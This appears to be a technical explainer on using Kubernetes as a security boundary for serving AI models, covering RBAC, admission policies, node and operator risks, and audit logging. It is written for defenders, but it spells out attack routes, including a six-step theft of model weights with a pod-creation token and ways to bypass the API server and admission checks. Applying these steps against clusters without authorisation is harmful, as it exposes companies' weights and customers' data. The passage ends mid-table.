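# Kubernetes as a security boundary for AI model serving

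## How Kubernetes runs a model server

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines. Users specify which programs to run, how many copies of each and how much memory to give them. Kubernetes then assigns the programs to machines, starts them and restarts them when they fail. Google released it in 2014, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the project.

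In its annual survey, CNCF (2026) found that 66% of organisations hosting generative models used Kubernetes for some or all of their inference (answering requests with a trained model). The share is probably lower among companies at large, since 98% of the organisations in the survey had adopted cloud-native techniques. Even in that sample, 44% ran no AI on Kubernetes. The designers of Kubernetes set out to keep programs running when machines fail, but a company that serves a model on it also relies on it to keep the model's weights secret and its customers' conversations apart.

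Kubernetes changes quickly. The current version, v1.37, came out on 26 August 2026. It moved 16 features to stable and 23 to beta, and added 27 as alpha, the experimental stage, where features are off by default. Version 1.38 is due on 16 December, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026).

### What a model server does

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced. A model server is a program that reads the weights from a disk or over the network, copies them into the memory of a GPU (a processor that does many calculations in parallel) and uses them to answer requests. Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, has about seven billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

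When a prompt arrives, the server splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model to get a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. It stores intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. It also handles many requests at once, because a GPU that serves one person at a time sits mostly idle. A single process therefore usually holds the text of several customers along with the model's weights.

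### From a specification to a running server

A Kubernetes cluster consists of a control plane and a set of physical or virtual machines that run users' programs. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* calls these machines nodes. The control plane stores the cluster's desired state and acts to bring it about.

The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, publish a worked example in vLLM's *Using Kubernetes*. It is a few pages of structured text describing four objects:

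- a claim on 50 GiB of disk space, where the server keeps its copy of the weights;
- a Secret, the object type for passwords and keys, which holds an access token for Hugging Face, the website that distributes the model;
- a Deployment, which calls for one copy of vLLM serving Mistral-7B, with one NVIDIA GPU;
- a Service, which gives the server a fixed address inside the cluster.

An engineer submits this text with a command-line tool, which sends the request to the API server, the component that handles requests to read or change the cluster's state. The API server checks who the sender is, whether that identity may make the change, and whether the change satisfies the cluster's admission policies. Then it writes the objects to etcd, the cluster's database. At this point the cluster has only a record that one Mistral server should exist, and the server is not yet running.

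The Deployment controller, a program in the control plane, reads the new Deployment and creates a ReplicaSet, an object that specifies how many identical pods should run. A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers placed together on one machine. A container is a program that the Linux kernel runs with its own files and a restricted view of everything else. Another controller detects that the ReplicaSet specifies one pod and none exists, so it creates a pod object, which is not yet assigned to a node. The scheduler, also part of the control plane, finds the unassigned pod, narrows the choice to nodes with a free GPU, picks one and records the choice through the API server.

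Every node runs an agent, the kubelet, which starts and stops pods as the API server directs. The kubelet on the chosen node has the local container runtime download vLLM's image (the packaged program and its files), attaches the disk, places the Hugging Face token in an environment variable and starts the container. vLLM downloads the weights, loads them into the GPU and starts listening on port 8000. The kubelet sends a request to the server's health address every few seconds, and once these checks succeed, the Service forwards traffic to the pod. vLLM's suggested test is a request to continue "San Francisco is a" for at most seven tokens.

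In this example, the kubelet first checks whether the server is alive 60 seconds after the container starts, then every 10 seconds. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container after three failed checks in a row, so if a server needs two minutes to fetch and load its weights, Kubernetes restarts its container at around 80 seconds and loading begins again. vLLM's remedy is to raise the number of failures allowed.

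Two other details are reasonable in a tutorial but are security risks in production. The image has the tag `latest`, which its publisher can attach to a new build at any time, so a pod that starts next month may run different code from today's under the same specification. The start command includes the flag `--trust-remote-code`, which lets vLLM run Python files that come with the model.

### Reconciliation

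Each component in this sequence compared what the cluster's records called for with what existed and acted on the difference, so vLLM started without anyone ordering it to run on a particular machine. This is called reconciliation, and the programs that do it are called controllers. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature a person has set. Most objects therefore have a spec, which holds the desired state, and a status, which holds the current state.

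Most controllers do their work through the API server. The Job controller, which handles tasks that run once and finish, sends the API server a request to create pods. The scheduler then assigns the pods to nodes, and the kubelets start their containers. The kubelet also runs its own loop, comparing each pod's specification with the containers running on the node. Anyone can write more controllers and run them as ordinary pods. These programs, called operators, often have wide permissions.

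Because the loops never stop, the cluster repairs itself. If the node with the Mistral pod loses power, the control plane marks the pod for deletion after a timeout, a controller creates a replacement in the same ReplicaSet, and the scheduler places it on a healthy node, provided one has a free GPU. Updates work similarly. When an engineer changes the image in a Deployment, its controller creates a second ReplicaSet and gradually replaces the old pods with new ones. The defaults in Kubernetes' *Deployments* keep at least 75% of the desired pods up during the change and allow at most 125%. With a single replica, those limits round to a minimum of one pod and a maximum of two, so the new server must be ready before the old one is removed, and the update temporarily needs a second GPU.

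An attacker who can edit the Deployment does not need to break into a node, because the same controllers and kubelet will fetch and start whatever image the new specification names. If an engineer deletes the resulting pod, a controller creates a replacement.

### What needs protection

The vLLM example already contains everything an attacker might want from a model-serving cluster, though the weights in it are public.

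| Asset | Where it sits in the example | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The 50 GiB disk, then GPU memory | A copy of the model, usable anywhere |
| Prompts and outputs | Network traffic, the server's memory, the KV cache, any logs | Customers' private text |
| Credentials | The Hugging Face token, in etcd and in the container's environment; the pod's own token for the Kubernetes API | Access to other systems |
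| Correct behaviour | The image, the weight files, the start command | A model that gives the attacker's answers |
| Availability | One GPU and one replica | An outage, or free computing |

Kubernetes assigns each pod a service account, which is its identity for calling the Kubernetes API, and normally places that account's token inside the container whether or not the program needs it. The token is easy to overlook because nobody wrote it into the pod specification. vLLM does not need it to answer prompts.

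Security responsibilities depend on who runs what. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to its hosted version of Kubernetes, the company is responsible for the underlying machines, network and storage. A customer that runs its own model there has security duties at every layer, including keeping the weights secret and unaltered.

### Boundaries and attackers

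A security boundary is a line that a stated attacker cannot cross without a flaw in the mechanism that enforces it. The idea comes from the "trust boundary" of threat modelling, a term that Shostack + Friends Blog traces to the second edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* in 2003. Whether something is a boundary depends on the attacker. The separation between two containers on one machine is a boundary against a program that would need a Linux kernel bug to get through it, but not against someone who can log in to that machine as superuser. Likewise, an engineer who has permission to read the Secret and sells the token has not crossed a boundary, however bad the result.

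This explains some apparent disagreement about what Kubernetes isolates. The Kubernetes project counts containers and namespaces, the named divisions of a cluster's API objects, among its isolation mechanisms. In an article on GPU pools that many teams share, CNCF asks for "hardware-enforced isolation, not namespaces and good intentions", but that article is about tenants who might attack each other. Namespaces may well be enough between two teams of one company that mostly want to avoid accidents.

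Four attackers cover most of the cases that matter for model serving.

The *requester* is a customer who can only send prompts to the model server, usually through a gateway, so any attack has to exploit the way the server handles requests. The requester might try to read another customer's text or, more crudely, send enough work to leave no capacity for other customers.

The *supplier* is a customer who brings a model or code for the platform to run, a service many hosting companies sell. With `--trust-remote-code` switched on, a model can include programs as well as data, so the supplier can run code inside a pod without breaking in.

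The *intruder* has taken over one pod that belongs to somebody else, perhaps through a bug in the model server or a tampered software package. Everything in that pod is already compromised, including the weights, the prompts passing through and the tokens. The remaining question is whether the intruder can also reach other pods on the same node, read data left on the GPU, or use the pod's own token to get to the API server.

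The *administrator* is anyone with administrator rights over the cluster or its machines, such as an employee, someone at the cloud provider, or a thief using an employee's password. Ordinary Kubernetes controls do little against these attackers, because they can change the controls. Hardware memory encryption helps against some of them, but Google Cloud warns that its Confidential GKE Nodes, which provide it, do not stop authorised users with access to the node itself.

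### Two design assumptions

Much of the protection Kubernetes gives against these attackers depends on changes to the cluster going through the API. Kubernetes' *Communication between Nodes and the Control Plane* describes a hub-and-spoke pattern in which all API traffic from nodes and pods ends at the API server, and no other control-plane component is meant to accept remote connections. This gives operators one place to check identities, apply admission policies and keep an audit log.

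The Kubernetes project publishes a list of ways to bypass the API server. A kubelet runs static pods, whose specifications it reads from a directory on the node or from a web address. If an admission policy rejects a static pod, the API server has no record of it, but the pod still runs. The kubelet also has a network interface, typically on port 10250, through which a caller with access can run commands in every container on the node. Admission policies do not check direct calls to this interface, and the Kubernetes audit log does not record them. Any client certificate that the etcd database trusts gives full access to all its data. Typically, even a certificate issued only for health checks gives this access. Someone with access to the node's files can also start containers directly through the container runtime's socket.

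All four routes require access that the requester lacks. A supplier or an intruder might get it through a careless configuration, such as a pod with write access to the node's directories or an open kubelet port. An administrator with superuser rights on a node already has the access needed for most of the routes.

The Kubernetes API governs what should run, but it has little control over what a program does once it is running, however the cluster is configured. An intruder who alters the model server in memory sends no request to the API server, and the Deployment still shows one pod desired and one pod healthy.

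The other assumption is that pods are interchangeable and, as Kubernetes' *Pods* puts it, "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities". According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the scheduler assigns a pod to a node once, and the pod never moves. If the node fails, a controller creates a "near-identical" pod with a new unique ID, possibly on a different machine. Deployments are meant for programs that usually keep no state of their own, so any copy can answer any request and losing one does little harm.

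Model servers only partly suit Kubernetes's practice of replacing pods. Every replica loads the same weights and only reads them, but a replacement may take minutes to load and needs a GPU that may not be free, and replicas that have served different customers hold different KV caches. Kubernetes has begun to add support for pods that are hard to replace. Version 1.37 includes alpha support for saving a running pod to a checkpoint and restoring it later, which also requires a container runtime that supports it.

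Operators also rely on pods being disposable when they respond to a suspected break-in by deleting the pod and letting a controller create a replacement. This removes only what was inside the pod. In the vLLM example, the server can write to the disk that holds the weights, and the disk outlasts the pod, so the replacement would load whatever files the intruder had left there.

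## What control of the Kubernetes API allows

Suppose a company has trained its own model and keeps the weights on a disk volume in a namespace called `models`. A deployment pipeline, a program that installs new versions automatically, has a service account whose only permission is to create pods in that namespace. Someone who steals the pipeline's token might still be able to read the weights, depending on what the cluster checks before starting a pod.

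### One request, step by step

When the pipeline opens an encrypted connection to the API server, it checks the server's certificate against the certificate of an authority it already trusts. Someone who can replace the pipeline's copy of the authority's certificate can pose as the API server and collect the token.

The API server then has to identify the caller. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it tries each authentication module the administrator has configured until one succeeds, and rejects the request if none does. A service-account token is a short text containing the account's name and a signature, which the API server verifies. The signature proves that the cluster issued the token but not who is presenting it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. The token that the kubelet places in a pod stops working once the pod is deleted, but one that an engineer made separately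 for a pipeline may last much longer.

Kubernetes has no objects for human users. Authentication yields a user name and perhaps some groups, all plain strings. If an administrator deletes a user's account but leaves its permissions in place, an attacker who opens an account with the same name inherits those permissions, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. Members of the `system:masters` group skip every later permission check, even if their role bindings are removed.

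In the authorisation step, the API server then checks whether a policy allows the named requester to create a pod in the given namespace. If several authorisation modules are in use, one approval is enough. In most clusters the deciding module is RBAC, so anyone who can write RBAC rules can subvert this step.

At admission, by contrast, any single module can reject the request. Admission modules also have access to the pod specification, including its image, volumes and service account, which authorisation modules do not. They can change the specification as well as reject it. Some clusters send objects to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for this review. Whoever controls the webhook's configuration can read every object the cluster admits and, with a webhook of the type that modifies objects, change them before they are stored. Admission does not apply to read-only requests,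 so it cannot stop a caller from reading a secret that RBAC allows it to read.

The API server validates the pod object and writes it to etcd. A client with a certificate that etcd trusts can change that record without passing any of the API server's checks.

The scheduler does not check who created a pod. Its placement rules can refer to node labels, so anyone who can edit node objects can relabel nodes to steer a model server towards a machine they control. A pod's creator can also name a node in the pod's specification, which bypasses the scheduler.

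Finally, the kubelet on that node starts the pod. It does not check whether the pod's creator was allowed to use the secrets and volumes listed in the pod's specification. A superuser on the node can read or change everything the kubelet handles.

### Permissions that only add up

RBAC uses four kinds of object. A Role lists permissions within one namespace, such as reading pods, and a ClusterRole is a similar list that belongs to no namespace. A RoleBinding grants the permissions in either list within one namespace to users, groups or service accounts, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants those in a ClusterRole across the whole cluster. In the examples in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a RoleBinding lets a user called dave read secrets in the `development` namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding to the same ClusterRole lets a group of managers read secrets in the whole cluster.

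RBAC has no deny rules, so a binding can only add permissions. To let engineers read every secret in `models` except the one that unlocks the weights, an administrator has to name each secret they may read. To find out what an identity can do, an administrator has to collect every binding that mentions it or any group it belongs to. All the service accounts in a namespace form one group and all authenticated callers form another, so a generous binding to either can give many accounts more access than their own bindings suggest. Wildcard rules can also grant more access over time, because they cover types of object added to the cluster later.

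RBAC can restrict reading or updating to objects with particular names, but it cannot restrict creation this way, because the new object's name may not be available to the API server when it authorises the request. The pipeline's permission to create the vLLM pod therefore covers creating any pod in the namespace, with any contents.

The API has a safeguard against users giving themselves more permissions. A user can create, change or bind a role only if they already hold all the permissions in it. The API server enforces this rule even when the cluster does not use RBAC for authorisation. Two special permissions, `escalate` and `bind`, exempt their holders from this rule.

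By default, service accounts outside `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, can do little more than read a description of the API. The token in the vLLM example is therefore almost useless to an intruder until someone grants its account more rights. An easy mistake is to grant a role to the service account named `default`, because every pod in the namespace uses that account unless its specification names another. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false keeps the token out of pods that do not need it.

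### Permissions worth more than they look

The built-in `view` role leaves out secrets, because some of them contain service-account credentials, and reading one would let the reader act as that account. The built-in `edit` role includes secrets and also allows its holder to run pods as any service account in the namespace. These roles give a first idea of how far a permission can extend beyond its name. Kubernetes lists others:

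| Permission | What it gives in practice |
| --- | --- |
| List or watch secrets | The contents of the secrets, which the response includes |
| Create pods, or objects such as Deployments that create them | Use of the namespace's secrets and volumes, and the rights of every service account in it |
| Create persistent volumes | Access to a node's own files, through a volume that points at a directory on the node |
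| `escalate` on roles | A way to write a role with more rights than its author has |
| `bind` on roles | A way to hand out a role whose rights the holder lacks |
| `impersonate` | The rights of the users the holder may impersonate |
| Create `serviceaccounts/token` | New tokens for existing service accounts |
| Create and approve certificate requests for API clients | A client certificate in any name, including a control-plane component's |
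| Patch a namespace | A chance to relax the pod-security level set for it |
| Get `nodes/proxy` | The ability to run commands in every pod on the node |

The permission in the last row is the easiest to misunderstand. `get` normally means reading, and monitoring tools have often held `nodes/proxy` to collect metrics from kubelets. But a client can open a two-way connection to the kubelet with a request that counts as a `get`, and run commands over it. Like any direct call to the kubelet, this bypasses admission control and the audit log. The Kubernetes project strengthened its warning about this permission in January 2026.

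### A token that may only create pods

The pipeline's token looks harmless by comparison. Its holder cannot list secrets, read logs, run commands in existing pods or open the weights volume through the API. A thief who has it can still get the weights:

1. The thief sends the API server a specification for a new pod in `models`. The token is genuine, so authentication succeeds.
2. RBAC finds that the service account may create pods in `models`, and approves. It does not consider what the pod contains.
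3. The specification names an image of the thief's choosing and asks for the volume that holds the weights. The thief has to know the name of the volume's claim, the object through which pods request it. The pipeline's own configuration files probably contain it.
4. Without a policy about images or volumes, admission lets the pod through.
5. The scheduler finds a node. The pod needs no GPU, since it only has to copy files.
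6. The kubelet attaches the volume and starts the image. The thief's program reads the weights and sends them out over the network.

No step involves a flaw in Kubernetes. Permission to create a pod also covers mounting a volume, which has no separate permission, and the same pod could mount the namespace's secrets too. Pod Security Admission, the built-in check on dangerous pod settings, does not prevent this because it is meant to keep pods from taking over nodes, and even its strictest level allows ordinary storage volumes.

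The most reliable control is to keep the pipeline out of the namespace that holds the weights. A pod can use only the volume claims in its own namespace, so if the weights are in `models` and the pipeline can create pods only in `builds`, step 3 fails. General Kubernetes guidance is also to use namespaces to separate different levels of trust and to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak. However, a pipeline that installs the model server must create pods in the same namespace as the weights. The company then needs an admission policy that accepts only approved images, from a registry (a store of images) that the thief cannot write to. Blocking outbound traffic from `models` makes it harder to send the weights away, but the thief's program can still read them.

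The namespace boundary has also had flaws. In September 2026 the Kubernetes project disclosed CVE-2026-2270 in the controller for StatefulSets, which are similar to Deployments but meant for programs that keep data. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026), a user with write access to StatefulSets and their revision records in one namespace could get the controller to create a pod in another. This is a confused deputy flaw, in which a program with wide rights uses them on behalf of a caller who lacks them. The project rated it medium, at 5.9 out of 10, and fixed it in versions 1.34.12, 1.35.9, 1.36.5 and 1.37.1. On older versions, a separate namespace may not protect the weights from someone who has those permissions elsewhere in the cluster.

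Attackers have created pods to get at a service account instead of a volume. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a break-in at a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025. The attackers compromised a developer's computer through a targeted phishing message and used the developer's open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of the service account used for automated deployments, which had broad permissions. With the token, the attackers listed secrets, planted a backdoor in a production pod and moved on to the exchange's financial systems, from which they stole millions in cryptocurrency. If the account had been limited to one namespace, the attackers would have needed another step to reach the rest of the cluster.

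In 2025, Unit 42 also saw suspicious activity that may have been token theft in 22% of cloud environments. The figure comes from a security vendor's own alerts, and the share with a confirmed theft is presumably lower.

### What one node yields

An attacker who gains root access on a node, by escaping from a container or through a privileged pod, can read the memory and files of every pod there. On a GPU node, these include any model weights loaded from disk and the prompts being processed. The attacker also gets the kubelet's credential for the API server.

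The design proposal *Kubelet authorizer* states that in Kubernetes 1.6 every kubelet's credential allowed it to read all secrets and change all node and pod objects, so one compromised machine endangered the others. Kubernetes addressed this with the Node authorizer, a module that handles only requests from kubelets. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet can read its own node object, the pods assigned to its node, and the secrets, configuration and volumes related to those pods. The limits on reading nodes and pods became stable in v1.34.

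Restricting what a kubelet can write requires the NodeRestriction admission plugin as well as the Node authorizer. The authorizer alone lets a kubelet modify other nodes and their pods, and the plugin limits it to its own node and the pods on it. An administrator has to enable both, and both apply only to a kubelet whose credential places it in the group `system:nodes` and names its node. Without such a credential, a kubelet keeps whatever rights the cluster gives it by other means, and the plugin does not restrict it. Clusters that grew out of old or home-made installations are worth checking for these gaps.

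With both controls working, the kubelet's credential gives an attacker little that was not already on the machine, but the tokens of other pods on the node may give much more. If a monitoring program runs on every node and its service account can read secrets in every namespace, an attacker who takes over any one node can take the monitoring pod's token and read all the cluster's secrets, despite the limits on the kubelet.

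The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends using the scheduler's placement rules to run powerful pods on as few nodes as possible and away from untrusted or publicly exposed pods. This advice is hard to follow for software that must run on every node. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, for example, places helper pods on each GPU node to install drivers and report the GPUs to the cluster. An administrator can limit what these pods' service accounts may do, but cannot move the pods off the nodes where customers' models run.

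Replacing tokens with another form of identity does not remove the problem. Some clusters use SPIRE, software that issues identities to programs after checking facts about them, such as which pod they run in. *The Machine With Many Faces* (Garzi, 2026) showed that a superuser on a compromised node can misuse these facts to pose as other programs on the same node and collect their identities. Any scheme that relies on the node to report which program is which has this weakness.

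### Operator programs

The most powerful service accounts on a node often belong to operator programs. Two operators, KServe and KubeRay, are common in AI serving. KServe turns a short description of a model into a running service, and KubeRay manages clusters of Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines. Both must create pods, directly or through other objects, in every namespace where their users work. By the same reasoning as in the stolen-token example, an operator that can create pods in every namespace can use every secret and volume in the cluster, even if its role doesn't grant access to secrets. The operator needs to create pods to do its job, so it would have this access even if the program had no bugs. An administrator can reduce the exposure by confining the operator to certain namespaces.

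Many operator programs have more permissions than they need. In *OperTraitors*, Yakim (2026) published an audit for Unit 42 and the tool used for it, OperTraitor, which collects the RBAC rules of operators installed in a cluster or listed in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model then compares each operator's documented purpose with its permissions, and the tool turns the difference into a risk score. Yakim found abandoned and overly permissive operators in the catalogue, and reports that developers often grant wildcard permissions to make installation go smoothly.

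The score depends on a language model's reading of documentation that may be incomplete, so a high score justifies a closer look but does not prove that an attacker can get in. Yakim's example of IBM's Turbonomic platform is firmer evidence. The tool led to the discovery of CVE-2026-6389, a vulnerability rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. According to CraftedSignal (2026), an attacker who exploits it can gain control of the whole cluster, and the remedy is to upgrade Turbonomic's `prometurbo` agent.

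Other counts suggest that broad permissions are widespread. RBAC Atlas' *Threat Landscape*, a survey of the RBAC rules that Kubernetes projects ship with, lists 190 findings of permission to read secrets across a cluster and 244 within a namespace. The survey counts findings rather than projects, and a few projects account for many of the serious findings. OpenEBS, a storage system, has 90 critical findings in its latest version alone. Some of the permissions are necessary, since a program that installs credentials for others has to handle secrets.

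The power to manage roles is riskier still. Red Hat's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) describes an operator program whose service account could create cluster-wide role bindings. Anyone with the account's token could make it a cluster administrator without exploiting a bug. The API should normally stop an account from granting permissions it lacks, so such an account must also have `bind` or already hold every permission it grants. Red Hat considers this setup common because many controllers create roles for the software they install. Checking one role at a time can miss the risk, which depends on how a running program, its service account and a binding are connected.

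A user can also exploit an operator program without stealing its token. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) examines attacks in which a user writes an object in their own namespace that refers to a resource in another. Kubernetes allows this because the user has permission to write the object. The operator program then follows the reference with its own wide permissions and acts on a resource that the user could not access directly. The study found this flaw in more than 14% of the operator programs it examined, and vendors including Google, Red Hat and NVIDIA confirmed cases. On a model-serving platform, a user could write an object that names another customer's storage credentials, and a controller could fetch them without checking who made the request.

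At least one operator made for AI platforms has a documented flaw. CraftedSignal's *Arbitrary Code Execution in trustyai-service-operator via Sidecar Injection* (2026) describes CVE-2026-15467, which affects the part of TrustyAI's operator that runs evaluation jobs for language models. A cluster user could add their own container to such a job, bypass the cluster's security policies and run arbitrary code. In effect, the controller created a pod that the user could not have created directly. This weakness is different from excessive permissions, and restricting the user's RBAC permissions would not fix it as long as the user could still submit evaluation jobs.

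### Secrets in etcd

By default, Kubernetes does not encrypt the secrets it stores in etcd. An administrator can have the API server encrypt them before writing, which protects them from someone who steals a backup or a disk. A caller with permission to read secrets can still read them, because the API server decrypts them before replying. Someone who controls the API server's machine can also obtain the decrypted values.

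Turning on encryption does not encrypt records already in etcd until something rewrites them, so an administrator who turned it on last year may still have unencrypted secrets there. Kubernetes has a built-in tool for rewriting stored data, which became stable in version 1.37, and its listed uses include rewriting data after encryption settings change. The same release added beta support for finding and removing objects that the API server can no longer decrypt, for instance because of a lost key. Previously, administrators had to edit etcd's data by hand to do this.

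Encrypting etcd does not protect a credential that has left the cluster. *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that researchers at GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, used leaked secrets to reach 44 active clusters, 30% of which had been exposed this way for more than two years. Encrypting etcd does not protect the model weights either, because they are stored on a volume that needs its own encryption. etcd holds the claim on that volume and perhaps the key to the storage service.

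### What the audit log records

The API server can write an audit log of the requests it receives and their outcomes. Unit 42 recommends watching this log for changes to cluster-wide role bindings, tokens used from unfamiliar network addresses and new pods in sensitive namespaces. Unit 42 also warns that the log may be switched off in badly configured clusters, which would hide the earliest stages of a break-in.

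In the stolen-token example, the log would record the pipeline's service account creating a pod in `models`, which the account does every day. At the metadata level, the log records the caller, the action and the object but not the request's contents, so it would not include the unfamiliar image or the request for the weights volume. Logging full requests would capture both, but it would make the logs larger and, if applied to secrets, copy their contents into the log. At either level, the log would not record the thief's program reading the files or sending them out, since neither involves the API server.

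The audit log has similar gaps for the other attacks. When an operator program follows a reference into another namespace, it makes the request under its own name, and such requests are part of its ordinary work. Direct calls to a kubelet and changes made inside etcd leave no entry. Detecting these attacks requires other records, such as network logs, storage access logs and monitoring of the programs running on each node.

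### Changes in 2026

Kubernetes narrowed several of these powers during 2026, but permission to create pods still grants the same access. Upgrades also take time to reach clusters. The project supports its last three releases, so a cluster on v1.35 can still be fully supported without the features that became stable later (Bisi, 2026, *Kubernetes Security*).

The most immediately useful change is fine-grained authorisation for the kubelet's interface, which has been stable since v1.36. Kubernetes (2026) presents it as a replacement for the broad `nodes/proxy` permission in common monitoring tasks. An administrator can now let a monitoring tool read a node's list of pods or its health status without also letting it run commands. The kubelet checks for the narrow permission first, then falls back to `nodes/proxy` (Kubernetes, *Kubelet authentication/authorization*). Old grants therefore keep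 working, and the risk remains until administrators remove them.

Impersonation can now also be limited to specific kinds of action. Under constrained impersonation, which reached beta in v1.36, a support tool needs one permission to act as a given user and another for each kind of action it takes in that user's name. A tool that helps engineers debug pods could list pods as a user without being able to read that user's secrets. Existing `impersonate` rules still work, so a cluster gains little until someone rewrites them.

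Anyone who copies the key that signs service-account tokens can forge a token for any service account. External signing, stable since v1.36, keeps that key in a separate system, so an attacker cannot copy it from the control plane. External signing does not protect against the theft of genuine tokens from pods.

Pod certificates, stable since v1.37, give a pod a private key and a certificate that the cluster renews automatically. A program can prove that it holds the key without sending it, whereas a token is sent whole and can be stolen by a malicious server or exposed in a log. The key is still inside the pod, so an intruder who has taken over the model server can use it too, and a superuser on the node can copy it. The administrator also has to choose and run a signer, the controller that issues the certificates, and anyone who takes over the signer can issue identities for other pods.

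## Admission policies and how they can be removed

The thief who stole the pipeline's token got the weights because RBAC approved a pod without checking its contents. The API server does check them at admission, so the company can stop the thief by writing admission rules. Most of these rules are themselves objects in the Kubernetes API, so the company also has to keep people from deleting them.

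### Ways to write a rule

The Pod Security Standards are the quickest rules to set up. An administrator applies one of three ready-made levels by labelling a namespace. The `privileged` level allows everything. `baseline` blocks the settings that most easily give a container control of its node, such as volumes that point at the node's own files, or privileged mode, which lifts most of the kernel's limits on a container. `restricted` also makes programs run as an ordinary user and give up nearly all special kernel rights. The label can make the API server reject offending pods, warn the user or add a note to the audit log, so a team can see what `restricted` would break before enforcing it.

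Administrators cannot add rules to these levels, which leave out much that matters for a model server. They do not restrict which registry an image comes from. A read-only root filesystem keeps a program from altering its own container's files. The US National Security Agency recommends one, but none of the levels requires it (Kubernetes, 2023). The security scanner Kubescape has its own rule for it.

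An admission webhook is a program that the company runs itself. For each matching change, the API server sends the program the object over HTTPS and waits up to ten seconds by default for a response, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. A validating webhook can allow or reject the change, and a mutating webhook can also edit the object. Because a webhook can run any code, it can, for example, check an image's signature with the registry. Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper, two widely used policy engines, work this way.

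Since v1.30, the API server can also evaluate custom rules without calling an external service. An administrator writes them as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. For example, the rule `object.spec.replicas <= 5` in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* rejects a Deployment with more than five copies. A CEL rule can use the old and new versions of the object, the namespace and the requester's identity, but it cannot fetch a signature from a registry, so some companies still need a webhook. MutatingAdmissionPolicy, which edits objects with CEL, became stable in v1.36.

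A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has no effect until an administrator creates a binding, a second object that sets where the policy applies and what happens when a rule evaluates to false. `Deny` rejects the request, `Warn` sends the user a warning and `Audit` records the violation in the audit log.

### Evaluation order and errors

The API server runs the mutating rules first, checks that the result is a valid object, and then runs the validating rules. A mutating webhook can change an object that another mutating webhook has already approved, so any rule that must hold for the stored object belongs in the validating stage.

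The `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens when a rule's check hits an error. `Ignore` lets the change through (the rule fails open), and `Fail` blocks it (the rule fails closed). The default is `Fail` for both webhooks and CEL policies.

With a failure policy of `Ignore`, an intruder who can slow the webhook past its timeout can get any change through. With `Fail`, a broken webhook blocks every change it is meant to check, including the replacement of a crashed model server. If the webhook runs as a pod in the cluster, its rules can also block its own replacement. Administrators often avoid this by exempting the webhook's namespace, but then anyone who can create pods in that namespace can bypass the rules.

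CEL policies make no network calls, so their errors usually come from the expressions. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-5793* includes a sample rule that checks whether any container has the privileged setting turned on. If a container omits its security settings, the rule has no such field to read and causes an error, so with `Fail` the API server rejects a harmless pod. `Ignore` can instead admit a pod that breaks the rule. If a rule requires every container to explicitly set `runAsNonRoot` to true, a pod whose containers all omit the setting causes an error and gets in.

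When a rule evaluates to false without an error, the binding determines what happens, not `failurePolicy`. A policy set to `Fail` with a binding set to `Audit` therefore does not block requests that violate the rule.

### A policy for the models namespace

The following policy covers the main risks in the vLLM example:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
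metadata:
  name: model-serving
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["pods"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
  failurePolicy: Fail
  variables:
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([]) +
      object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
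  - message: Pin every image by digest
    expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
      c.image.matches('@sha256:[0-9a-f]{64}$'))
  - message: No privileged containers
    expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
      !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false))
  - message: Attach disks read-only
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
      !has(v.persistentVolumeClaim) ||
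      v.persistentVolumeClaim.?readOnly.orValue(false))
  - message: Use the sandboxed runtime class
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?runtimeClassName.orValue('') == 'sandboxed-gpu'
  - message: Turn off the automatic API token
    expression: >-
      !object.spec.?automountServiceAccountToken.orValue(true)
```

The `orValue` parts supply a value when a field is missing, which avoids the errors described above. A digest is a hash of an image's contents, so it always identifies the same build, while the tag `latest` can be moved to a different one. The runtime class selects the software that isolates the container from its node. The last rule turns off the automatic service-account token, though a pod's author can still explicitly request one as a volume.

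The read-only rule applies to every disk that a pod attaches through a claim, because a rule about one named claim would miss a second claim on the same data. This stops vLLM from downloading weights to its disk, as it does in the tutorial, so the company has to fill the disk some other way. Alternatively, it could package the weights as an image in a container registry and let the kubelet mount them as a read-only volume, a feature that became stable in Kubernetes v1.36. The digest rule would then need another line, because it does not check images used as volumes.

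A binding applies the policy to the `models` namespace with the action `Deny`. It should select the namespace by the label `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, which the API server sets to the namespace's name. With any other label, someone who can edit the namespace could change the label so that the policy no longer applies.

### Four requests

With no other admission rules in the namespace, the policy gives these results. It admits two requests that it should reject, and the last column shows the effect of correcting the policy.

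| Request | Policy as written | After two corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM's tutorial Deployment | Deployment stored, its pod rejected | Same |
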